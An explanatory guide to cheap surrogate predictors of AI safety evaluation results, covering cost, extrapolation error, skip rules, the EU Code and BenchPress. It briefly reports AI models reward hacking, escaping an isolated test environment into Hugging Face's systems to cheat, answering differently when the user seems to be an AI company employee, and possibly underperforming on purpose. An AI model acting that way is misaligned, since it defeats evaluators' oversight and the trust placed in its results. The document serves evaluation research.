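# Using cheap surrogate predictors of model behaviour in safety evaluation

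## What a surrogate predictor is and what it replaces

A surrogate predictor is a cheap way to estimate the result of an expensive test without running all of it. In AI safety, the expensive test is a safety evaluation, a structured trial of whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, or how often it does something unwanted, such as cheat on a task. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these evaluations on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, often shortly before release. The target model is the one whose behaviour they want to know. The full evaluation consists of running the target model on the whole test and grading the results. Anything cheaper that helps predict the result is a surrogate, such as a sample of the test questions, a score on another test or the record of an older model.

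### The parts of a full evaluation and their cost

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent research group METR, describes the steps of one full evaluation. It is a regularly updated record of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. The test has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a program can check. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions, so that it works as an agent over many steps. The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model to perform as well as it can. METR uses a small separate set of tasks to pick the scaffold that suits the model and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. Staff then run the full test, with six independent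 runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all.

Evaluators repeat each task because a language model's output is partly random, so a single attempt can't show whether the model succeeds every time or only sometimes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

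Grading is mostly automatic, but software and human reviewers also search the runs for reward hacks, in which the agent passes a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. The runs should take about a day, but infrastructure breaks and tasks need fixing, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Building the test costs more than running it once. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), Rein, a METR researcher, estimated from memory that paying people to attempt the main set of tasks had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He said that creating the tasks is harder and even more expensive. A group can spread these costs over every model it tests, but only until models become too capable for the tasks to measure. METR already warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

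The cost of running an evaluation depends on how many runs there are and how long each may last. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which puts AI agents through standard tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks (tests with a common score), according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is under two dollars a run, but running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Longer runs cost more. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute let agents use up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the average run cost around $10. At that price, 100 tasks with ten attempts each cost about $10,000. Trials with human participants are harder still to run. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes studies in *Frontier Capability Assessments*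 in which novices carry out part of a simulated attack with and without a model's help, and acknowledges that these may not be feasible for every model.

For a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training, most of these sums are small, and calendar time is probably the tighter limit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators get anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 business days with a model before its release. AISI and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short for a process like METR's. Developers also test far more often than their release documents suggest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, point out that researchers repeatedly run the same benchmarks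 during development to compare versions of a model. Developers can tolerate a two-week test once per release, but they can't run one on every version.

### Capability and misbehaviour

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the evaluator makes it try. A misbehaviour evaluation tests how often a model does something undesired, either of its own accord or because a user asks. The underlying tendency is called the model's propensity. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why a dangerous skill and a tendency to break rules can each occur without the other. A model may obediently help a criminal, and a model with no dangerous skill may break rules in an attempt to be useful. Both appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of the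 company Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes current examples of misbehaviour evaluations in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The average for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0%. Another benchmark measures misbehaviour on request, using the chance that one attempt at a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) gets help with chemical weapons. For the same model, that chance was 5.7%.

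Elicitation plays different roles in capability and propensity evaluations. A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, so more elicitation effort brings the evaluator closer to that limit, and developers often test a version of the model with reduced refusals. A propensity evaluation measures how often a model behaves a certain way under particular conditions, so pushing the model harder changes those conditions and the evaluator ends up measuring a different rate.

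Even a full capability evaluation tends to underestimate what a model can do. In AISI's study, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens per attempt, so a test with the lower limit would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A surrogate predicts the test result, so even a perfect surrogate will miss any capability that the test misses.

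### Simulators and emulators

Scientists had this problem before AI evaluators did. They use simulators, which are computer models of real systems such as the climate or a building's heating, and a single run can be very slow. Statisticians therefore use a limited number of runs to build a faster stand-in, called an emulator. MUCM's *Definition of Term*, a glossary entry from a British research project on uncertainty in complex models, gives the example of a simulator that computes the temperature of a nuclear reactor's core from the flow of gas through the reactor. For any gas flow, the emulator returns a probabilistic prediction of the temperature the simulator would compute. An emulator must include this uncertainty by definition, so a curve that returns only a best guess is a surrogate but not an emulator.

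Most emulators are Gaussian processes, which treat the simulator's outputs at different settings as random quantities that are more strongly correlated the closer the settings are. The simplest case has one completed run and no noise. Suppose the statistician expected 400 degrees at every setting, with a standard deviation of 20, and the run gave 410. At a new setting whose output has correlation *r* with that run, the emulator predicts 400 + 10*r* degrees, with a standard deviation of 20√(1 − *r*²). At a nearby setting with *r* = 0.9, the prediction is 409 degrees with a standard deviation of 8.7. At a distant setting with *r* = 0.1, it is 401 degrees with a standard deviation of 19.9, almost the same as the statistician's estimate before the run.

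So the uncertainty grows with distance from the known runs, as it should. But *r* comes from an assumed rule for how quickly correlation fades with distance, so the growth is only as reliable as that rule. In *Constraining the initial state granularity with bulk observables in Au+Au collisions* (2010), a physics paper that uses an emulator for collisions of gold nuclei, changing the assumed correlation length drastically alters the emulator.

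A language model under test is like a simulator in that each run costs money and the evaluator wants to know the outcome of runs nobody has made. However, a language model is harder to emulate than a simulator.

The model's outputs are random, whereas many scientific simulators are deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Epidemiologists and ecologists also use random simulators, so statisticians have some experience with them. Emulating a random simulator can take many more runs. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (Baker, Challenor and Eames, 2019) cites a recommendation of 10 runs per input dimension for a deterministic simulator, and a study of random simulators that used up to 25 times as many. With three inputs, that is 30 runs compared with up to 750. The paper also warns that the usual checks on an emulator can miss serious faults when the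 simulator is random.

A reactor simulator takes numerical inputs, so two gas flows are close if their values are close. A language model takes text, and two prompts that differ by one word may get opposite replies. Someone has to choose a measure of distance between texts before a correlation rule can be applied to them.

Many surrogates predict from one model to another, so each past model supplies only one data point. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public benchmark scores for 188 models but had 84 left after merging duplicates and dropping models with too few results. Gray Swan's cheating benchmark covers 20 models. Evaluators who are short of data cannot obtain a new frontier model halfway between two existing ones, whereas an engineer can rerun a simulator at whatever setting would be most informative.

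Finally, the model may react to being tested, whereas a reactor simulator computes the same temperature whoever runs it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes experiments from August 2026 in which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company.

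### What surrogates replace

Surrogates differ most usefully in the part of the work that they spare the evaluator.

- Most of the test items. The evaluator runs a sample of the questions or tasks and infers the score on the rest. Hugging Face cites a method that estimates scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,000 questions, from 100 of them with an error of about 2%.
- The whole test. The evaluator predicts the score from the target model's results on other tests, as when a developer has scores in mathematics and programming and uses them to estimate a score in hacking.
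- The target model. A smaller, earlier or unfinished model takes the test in its place. Some developers are exploring tests on a snapshot saved during training, followed by automatic checks that later changes stayed small, though Frontier Model Forum considers these techniques not yet reliable.
- The deployment. Instead of waiting to see how the model treats real users, the evaluator takes old conversations with a previous model, has the new one write the next reply, and counts the bad replies.
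- The rare failures that no affordable test would show. The evaluator fits a curve to the worst results in a modest test and extends it to the scale of real use. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching even one failure, while ten million uses will produce about ten.

One prediction can combine several of these. For example, a developer might run a tenth of the tasks on a snapshot of the model. The prediction then has error both from sampling the tasks and from using a different version of the model.

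### Interpolation, extrapolation and error

Suppose a dozen past models have taken both a cheap programming benchmark and an expensive hacking test. The weakest scored 30 points on the benchmark and 5% on the hacking test, and the strongest scored 60 points and 40%. An evaluator fits a curve to these results and uses it to predict a new model's hacking score from its benchmark score. If the new model scores 45 points on the benchmark, the prediction is an interpolation, because past models scored both above and below that. If it scores 75 points, the prediction is an extrapolation, meaning a prediction for a model, input or scale outside the range on which the evaluator fitted the surrogate.

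Different curves can agree reasonably well within the range of past models' scores but differ outside it. At 45 benchmark points, a straight line through the two end points gives 22.5%, while a logistic curve through the same points, the S-shape common for success rates, gives about 16%. Evaluators can check which is closer using past models that scored near 45. At 75 points, the line gives 57.5% and the logistic curve about 70%, but there are no past models to check against. Both could also be wrong if the harder hacking tasks need some skill that the programming benchmark doesn't measure.

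Running an evaluation at a larger scale can take a surrogate out of its range, just as a stronger model can. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI is now developing ways to forecast such results from smaller runs. It also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a forecast that assumed the older models' curve would underestimate the newer models' gains.

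The signed error of a prediction is the real result minus the predicted one. The straight line predicts a score of 57.5% for the model with 75 benchmark points. If the model scores 70%, the signed error is +12.5 points, and if it scores 45%, the error is −12.5 points. For a measure of danger, a positive error is the worrying kind, because the danger was greater than predicted.

Researchers often summarize a surrogate's accuracy over many predictions with the median error, which is the middle error when they are ranked by size, ignoring signs. With signed errors of −3, −1, +2, +4 and +15 points, the median error is 3. It would still be 3 if the last error were +40. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a median error of 4.6 points for their method of predicting benchmark scores, so half of the predictions missed by more than that. The median alone doesn't show how much more, or in which direction.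 Some of any such error comes from the real tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that randomness in a model's answers can shift a benchmark score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and that changing the testing software can shift it by more than 5.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the next real result with a stated probability. An evaluator who gives a 90% interval of 18 to 34% expects about nine in ten such intervals to contain the result. If the misses fall evenly on both sides, about one result in twenty will be above the range. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attach a 90% interval to each of their predictions. The stated probability comes from past cases, so intervals that held for models scoring between 5 and 40% may fail far more often for a model that scores 70%.

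## Setting the decision and the error it can bear

An evaluator has to know what decision a surrogate's predictions will inform before building it, because the decision determines how much error is acceptable. A ten-point error does little harm if the evaluator only wants to know which test to run first, but it could be disastrous if a company relies on the prediction to release a model.

### The quantity, the threshold and the baselines

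The evaluator has to specify the test, the model version, the tools and token limit, and the number of attempts per task, because "the model's hacking ability" is too vague to predict. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. If past models had ten attempts and the target model gets one, a surrogate fitted to the old scores predicts the wrong quantity.

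Elicitation needs the same care, because a surrogate fitted to results from weak elicitation will predict only what weak elicitation would find. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, sets a minimum for the full evaluation. Developers who sign the Code agree to elicit a model at least as well as the relevant criminals could, and to give it the same tools it is expected to have in use.

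The threshold is the score at which someone acts, for example by adding safeguards or postponing a release. Companies often define thresholds for dangerous capabilities in words rather than scores. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. A surrogate predicts a number, so someone has to choose a test score to represent the verbal threshold. It makes sense to set that score low. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

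Choosing a score adds an assumption, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and justify such assumptions. They say a low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test tasks must also fail at the dangerous task. The assumption would be false if the model could cause the harm by some other route.

The evaluator should also write down the trivial predictions that the surrogate has to beat, such as the previous model's score, or that score plus the usual gain between generations. If the last four models scored 2, 4, 6 and 8%, adding the usual gain predicts 10% for the next, so an elaborate surrogate that also predicts 10% has added nothing yet.

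### Three uses with rising demands

The least demanding use of a surrogate is to decide which tests to run first. A developer with a dozen tests and one week can start with those where the surrogate predicts the most worrying results. All the tests still run, so a bad prediction only causes delay. The surrogate needs only to get the order roughly right.

Tracking a model during training requires more of a surrogate. Developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and want to know when its abilities jump. The European Commission asks for light tests at preset points, such as a given amount of training compute. A surrogate whose scores are always five points too low can still reveal a jump, but one whose error changes during training may hide it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some dangers arise before release, because a model may take unexpected actions in a controlled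 setting or someone may steal it. It also recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores, which can come from a broken test or from a model that underperforms on purpose. Still, a full evaluation before release can catch most of what the surrogate missed.

That protection disappears when the surrogate replaces the full evaluation in a release decision. The predicted level then has to be right, and the evaluator also needs to know how likely a large error is.

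### The skip rule

Let *p* be the probability that the full evaluation would put the target model over the threshold. Let *C* be the cost of that evaluation, including staff time and delay, and let *L* be the loss if the model is over the threshold and nobody finds out before release. Running the evaluation costs *C* whatever the result. Skipping it costs nothing if the model is below the threshold and *L* if it is above, which averages out at *p* × *L*. So the developer should skip only if

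*p* × *L* < *C*, or equivalently *p* < *C*/*L*.

Suppose a company has a test of 1,000 cyber tasks and gives a model one attempt at each. If the model solves 20% or more, the company must add safeguards before release. The surrogate forecasts that the target model will solve 10%.

The forecast is half the threshold, but whether that margin justifies skipping the full run depends on the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a full run, the probability of crossing the threshold must be below 1/20, or 5%. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the probability must be below 0.1%. The company therefore needs to estimate the chance that the signed error is +10 points or more. This requires an interval around the forecast, which a limited number of real runs can then narrow.

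If each run cost $10, as in AISI's hacking study, the full test would cost $10,000. A loss 1,000 times as large would be $10 million, and a single large cyberattack can do more damage than that, so the strict limit is plausible. But if staff time and a delayed release raised the cost of the evaluation to $1 million, a $10 million loss would be only ten times as large, and the limit would be 10%. People will disagree about these figures, but a developer who skips the test is making an implicit judgement about them, even without writing them down.

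A record of past predictions can't show on its own that a surrogate meets a limit of 0.1%. Suppose a surrogate had predicted all 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data without once under-predicting by ten points. At 95% confidence, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3.5%. That is within the 5% limit, if the new model resembles the old ones, but 35 times the 0.1% limit.

The rule also assumes that the full evaluation would catch every crossing and that the company would then prevent the loss. If the evaluation would catch only half of the dangerous models, running it saves half as much and the 5% limit rises to 10%. This makes a poor test easier to skip, but the sensible response is to improve the test. The cost of the safeguards should also be subtracted from *L*, which raises the limit further. But a full evaluation yields more than a score, and that lowers the limit.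 The European Commission wants evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which a predicted percentage can't replace.

### Why the direction of an error matters

Suppose the threshold is 20%. If the surrogate forecasts 25% for a model that would score 10%, the company runs a full evaluation it didn't need and loses *C*. If the surrogate forecasts 10% for a model that would score 25%, the company releases the model without safeguards and loses *L*. When *L* is 20 times *C*, one such miss loses as much as 20 needless evaluations. Frontier Model Forum reports that, for this reason, developers may deliberately send too many models for further testing. Many under-predictions are harmless, though. A forecast of 3% for a model that would score 8% doesn't change the decision, because both figures are below the threshold.

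A median error does not distinguish between these cases. Suppose two surrogates have each been checked on 100 past models. The first has a median error of 4 points but never under-predicts by more than 8. The second has a median error of 1 point but under-predicts by more than 10 on eight of the models. For a forecast of 10% and a threshold of 20%, the second is the worse choice despite its lower median error, because its record suggests a miss rate of about 8% and the company can tolerate at most 5%.

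### Comparing a new model with an assessed one

Developers already skip slow tests based on the results of quick ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual method as a relative capability assessment, in which the developer runs the same benchmarks on the new model and on one that has already been thoroughly assessed. These benchmarks include general tests of science and reasoning as well as tests more directly related to the danger, such as biology questions. The developer may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the scores approach a concerning level. The comparison takes days, while deeper testing of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks or longer.

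The developer can stop there if the new model scores below one that was safe without safeguards, or about the same as one that particular safeguards made safe, provided the new model will get the same safeguards. If the new model beats every reference model, the decision depends on how far it is from the threshold and how well benchmark scores track real ability. A small gain could matter near the threshold, but far from it a modest gain needn't lead to deeper tests, since even a large measurement error wouldn't bring the model close. The skip rule uses the same reasoning with numbers, whereas the Forum doesn't specify how far is far enough. Some developers set in advance a gain or a period of time that triggers deeper testing regardless.

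The comparison can fail when a model gains an ability that the benchmarks don't cover, such as operating a computer. In that case, the Frontier Model Forum recommends asking experts whether the ability changes the risk, even if the model's benchmark scores are lower than its predecessor's.

Google has a formal version of this procedure. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, it assesses the model fully against its capability levels. For later versions, it does a simpler check of features such as size and general benchmark scores, sometimes with light versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities. It repeats the full assessment if a version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case for releasing it.

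Two Google releases show how much the choice of reference model matters. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on results for Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model that had reached none of the critical levels, so the prediction runs from a stronger model to a weaker one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies instead on results for the model's predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The new version is better at software engineering and agent work, so this prediction runs from a weaker model to a somewhat stronger one, and it depends on the developer's finding of no material gains in the dangerous domains. Google DeepMind concludes that the new model is "unlikely" to reach any of the levels but gives no probability, so an outsider can't compare that conclusion with a limit such as 5% or 0.1%.

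### The EU Code's rule on similar models

The EU Code lets a developer rely on a similar model, but only for limited purposes. The rule applies separately to each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and requires a "safe reference model". The European Commission accepts a model as a reference if it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report. A model already on the market when the Code appeared can qualify without that assessment. In either case, the developer must know the reference model well, as it does if it built the model, and must have no other reason to think the risk unacceptable.

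The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets all of these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
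- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model, and must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

A developer that meets the conditions doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators or give outside researchers free access to the model for that risk. It can also omit some regular updates and public summaries. But the listed exemptions don't include the developer's own model evaluations, so the rule doesn't generally permit a developer to replace the full evaluation with a surrogate. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it left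 out.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, illustrates the rule with a developer that trains three sizes of model at once, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. A new model that outscores all its predecessors would normally fail the benchmark condition, so the rule avoids the most dangerous kind of extrapolation, at least for capabilities. The rule protects less well against worse propensities, because it does not require developers to benchmark them and covers only differences that the developer knows about or has reason to suspect.

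### Prediction evaluations

None of these procedures measures how well the developer predicts. Chan suggests testing this directly in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a proposal published by the research organisation GovAI. In a prediction evaluation, forecasters see a model's results on one set of tests and predict its results on a second set before anyone runs those tests.

In Chan's main example, a developer needs a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The developer submits the model with its own test results. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail to the developer without letting the developer run them. The developer then predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator compares the predictions with the actual results. If the predictions are little better than chance,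 the regulator can demand more testing or stricter monitoring, or block the release.

Chance is a weak standard when most answers are the same. If a model solves 10% of 1,000 tasks, someone who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Chan proposes a better baseline, a control group of forecasters who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. The skip rule also needs a probability, so an evaluator who uses it should ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

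Chan agrees that underestimating a capability may do more harm than overestimating it, but a regulator that scores predictions by penalizing only underestimates would encourage developers to always predict high. The regulator could also grade the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalize developers who consistently overestimate.

Chan is unsure whether grading developers on how well they predict their test results is worth the trouble. A developer that doubts its results could run more tests instead. It may also turn out that nobody can predict such results well, which would leave little point in grading each developer. For a surrogate, the answer to the first objection is that the extra tests both provide evidence about the current model and show how far to trust the surrogate on the next one. The second benefit builds up slowly. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that forecasters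 of AI capabilities had no track record yet, and that they might have few generations of models in which to build one before the models became dangerous.

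## Predicting a score from other scores or from a few test items

Researchers can easily test how well a method predicts scores on ordinary benchmarks, because developers publish thousands of them. They can hide some of the scores, predict them and compare the predictions with the actual scores. The predictions can be based on the target model's scores on other tests, which cost nothing if someone has already run those tests, or on its results on a small part of the test itself.

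### How BenchPress fills in a missing score

BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos built at Microsoft, predicts scores from other scores. It starts from a table of public results with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Of the table's 11,172 cells, 2,604 (23.3%) contain a score. BenchPress estimates the empty ones by matrix completion, which recommender systems use to predict how a customer would rate a product.

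It works as follows:

1. **Logit transform.** BenchPress replaces each percentage score *s* with log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), because scores bunch together near 0 and 100. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so the step from 90 to 99 counts for slightly more than the step from 50 to 90.
2. **Standardisation.** For each benchmark, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. A value of +1 then means one standard deviation above the average model, whether the test is easy or hard.
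3. **Offsets.** It computes how far each model is above or below average on the tests it has taken, and does the same for each benchmark.
4. **Rank-2 correction.** It gives each model two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each benchmark two numbers, *b*₁ and *b*₂. The correction for a cell is *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂.
5. **Reversal.** It adds up the offsets and the correction, then undoes the first two steps to get a percentage.

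"Rank 2" means that the correction assumes models differ in only two ways, such as being better at coding than at mathematics. Each model has a value for how much of each trait it has, and each benchmark has a value for how much each trait affects its scores. BenchPress solves for the models' values while holding the benchmarks' values fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until the known cells fit well. A penalty on large values keeps it from fitting noise.

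Suppose a model averages 0.5 standard deviations above the others on the tests it has taken. Its two numbers are 1 and −0.5, and the target benchmark's are 0.3 and 0.4. The benchmark's offset is zero because standardisation removed it. Multiplying each pair of numbers and adding the products gives a correction of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which brings the total to 0.6. If scores on that benchmark have an average logit of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted logit is also 0.6, which is a score of about 65%.

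Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because a simpler completion method predicted hidden scores best at rank 2. The strongest pattern in the completed table is general capability, with scores on all benchmarks rising together. The next separates long-context and coding tests from web-search and competition mathematics tests. In smaller tables with no empty cells, they also found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a table with 13 benchmarks had only six models, and two factors will explain much of the variation among six models almost regardless of the scores.

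### How close the predictions come

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding some of each model's scores and predicting them from all the remaining scores. Its median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing the benchmark's average and about 8 for adjusting that average for the model's overall strength. BenchPress's advantage was smaller on scores from HELM, a public leaderboard, where its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for guessing the benchmark's median.

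The predictions also preserve most rankings. When two models' real scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress put them in the right order 92.1% of the time. It was less good at finding the best models, identifying 72% of the true top tenth on a typical benchmark. An evaluator looking for the most dangerous models would care more about the 72% figure.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos then asked which benchmarks a developer should run if it can run only five. The best set they found was GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (both expert-level questions), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), the Codeforces rating (programming contests) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles). With these five as probes, the median error over each model's scores was 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for a cheaper set.

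Both figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because the probe scores themselves count as predictions with zero error and because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes on the same table they used to measure the error. They warn that the result doesn't estimate how well a fixed set of probes would work on new models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a stricter test that simulated the arrival of a new model. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, they fitted BenchPress only on earlier models, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

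Revealed scores count as zero error here too, which lowers the median error more as more scores are revealed. The typical target model had 34 scores, so revealing ten makes 29% of its errors zero, and roughly 70% of the actual predictions have errors larger than the median over all 34. The most extreme case is xAI's Grok 3 Beta, which had only 21 scores and a median error of 0.5 points with ten revealed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, so ten zeros made little difference, and its median error was 5.7 points. Someone who has ten scores for a new model and wants to predict an eleventh should expect an error closer to Sonnet's than to 2.57 points.

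The choice of error measure also matters. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses a version of the BenchPress table with 83 models and 49 tasks, holds out whole models, and measures root-mean-square error, which large misses dominate. With 15 benchmarks selected, kernel ridge regression, a standard method, did little better than guessing each task's average. MatrixFormer, the paper's own method, had 23% lower error than kernel ridge. This comparison uses the BenchPress data rather than the BenchPress method, but it suggests that a method with a low median error can still make misses large enough to erase most of its advantage over guessing the average.

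### What makes a score predictable

Prediction errors are about 40 times as large for some models as for others. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible causes, either by checking whether a feature correlated with the error or by deleting data and refitting. Eight of the causes held up on both error measures.

A benchmark is easier to predict when:

- many models have taken it;
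- another benchmark's scores closely track its own;
- the models' scores on it are close together.

A model is easier to predict when:

- many of its own scores are known;
- the table includes another model with a very similar profile;
- the table includes models released not long before it;
- it is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem before answering;
- its scores are generally high.

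Removing every benchmark on the same topic as the one being predicted didn't noticeably worsen predictions, and the evidence that having other models from the same developer helps was too weak to support a conclusion. A mathematics score can therefore predict a coding score well if the two have been correlated in the past, but that correlation isn't guaranteed to continue.

The finding about close scores could mislead a safety evaluator. If every past model has scored between 0 and 2% on a test of weapons design, the next score looks very predictable, and a method that predicts about 1% will have an excellent record. But that record doesn't help the evaluator predict when a model will first pass many of the tasks.

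### A language model as the predictor

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried GPT-5.5 as a predictor. For each hidden score, they gave it the target model's known scores and the results of the five models most correlated with the target. Its median error was 3.5 points when they included the real names of the models and benchmarks, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. The error rose to 4.7 when they replaced the names with neutral labels.

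The names could have helped GPT-5.5 in two ways. They may have let it use background information, such as that a certain benchmark is unusually hard, which would also help it predict a new model's scores. GPT-5.5 may also have memorised the hidden scores, since they were public. An unreleased model has no public scores, so 4.7 is the safer figure for an evaluator to plan with. GPT-5.5 also needs a separate paid query for each score, while BenchPress fills in the whole table at once.

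### Running a sample of the test

An evaluator who can run part of the test doesn't need scores from other benchmarks. The simplest method is to draw items at random and report the share that the model passes. If the true pass rate is *p* and the sample has *n* items, the standard error is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true rate of 50%, that is 7.1 percentage points with 50 items and 3.5 with 200. Sampling saves little when a test is already short, as many agent tests are. Toolathlon, a test of tool use in BenchPress's table, has only 108 tasks.

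Many researchers have tried to get more information from each item by choosing items carefully. One approach groups questions that past models tended to get right or wrong together, runs one question from each group and weights the result by the size of the group. Another borrows item response theory from human exams. In its simplest form, each question has a difficulty *d* and each model an ability *θ*, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *d*)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Once the evaluator has estimated a model's ability from a few questions, the formula gives its chance of answering each of the others correctly.

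These approaches need the item-by-item results of many past models, which a new safety test won't have. *Scales++* (2025) avoids this need by choosing items by content. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and the ratings determine the subset. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the method cuts the cost 18-fold with an average error of 2.9%.

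*Learning More from Less* (2026) covers the case where only a few past models have taken the test. It chooses a subset of items and describes every item on the test by the share of past models that solved it. It then runs the target model on the subset, fits a regression that relates the model's successes to that share, and applies the regression to the whole test. With few past models, this method ranked new models more reliably than a regression that used each past model's results separately.

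### Predicting success item by item

An assessor is a predictor that estimates how likely a particular model is to succeed on a test item, based on the item's features. The evaluator trains it on items the model has already attempted. The assessor can then estimate the probability of success on each new item without running the model, and the average of those probabilities predicts the total score.

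*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard way to compare assessors. It uses the results of 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, some for training and others for testing. It also tests the trained assessors on unfamiliar material, using 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The assessors must predict each result without seeing the model's answer. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of 0.8 for an item that the model solves has a squared difference of 0.04.

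Such predictors can fail on unfamiliar tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned to predict their own success on questions satisfactorily but struggled with novel tasks. An assessor can fail by being poorly calibrated. It is well calibrated if, for example, the model succeeds on about 70% of the items that the assessor gives a 70% chance of success. For predicting a total score, calibration matters more than getting each item right. Suppose an assessor gives 30% to every item in a test and the model passes 30% of them. The assessor can't tell easy items from hard ones, but it predicts the total perfectly. If it instead separates easy items from hard ones but gives every item a probability ten percentage points too low, its predicted total is also ten percentage points too low, and adding more items won't correct the error.

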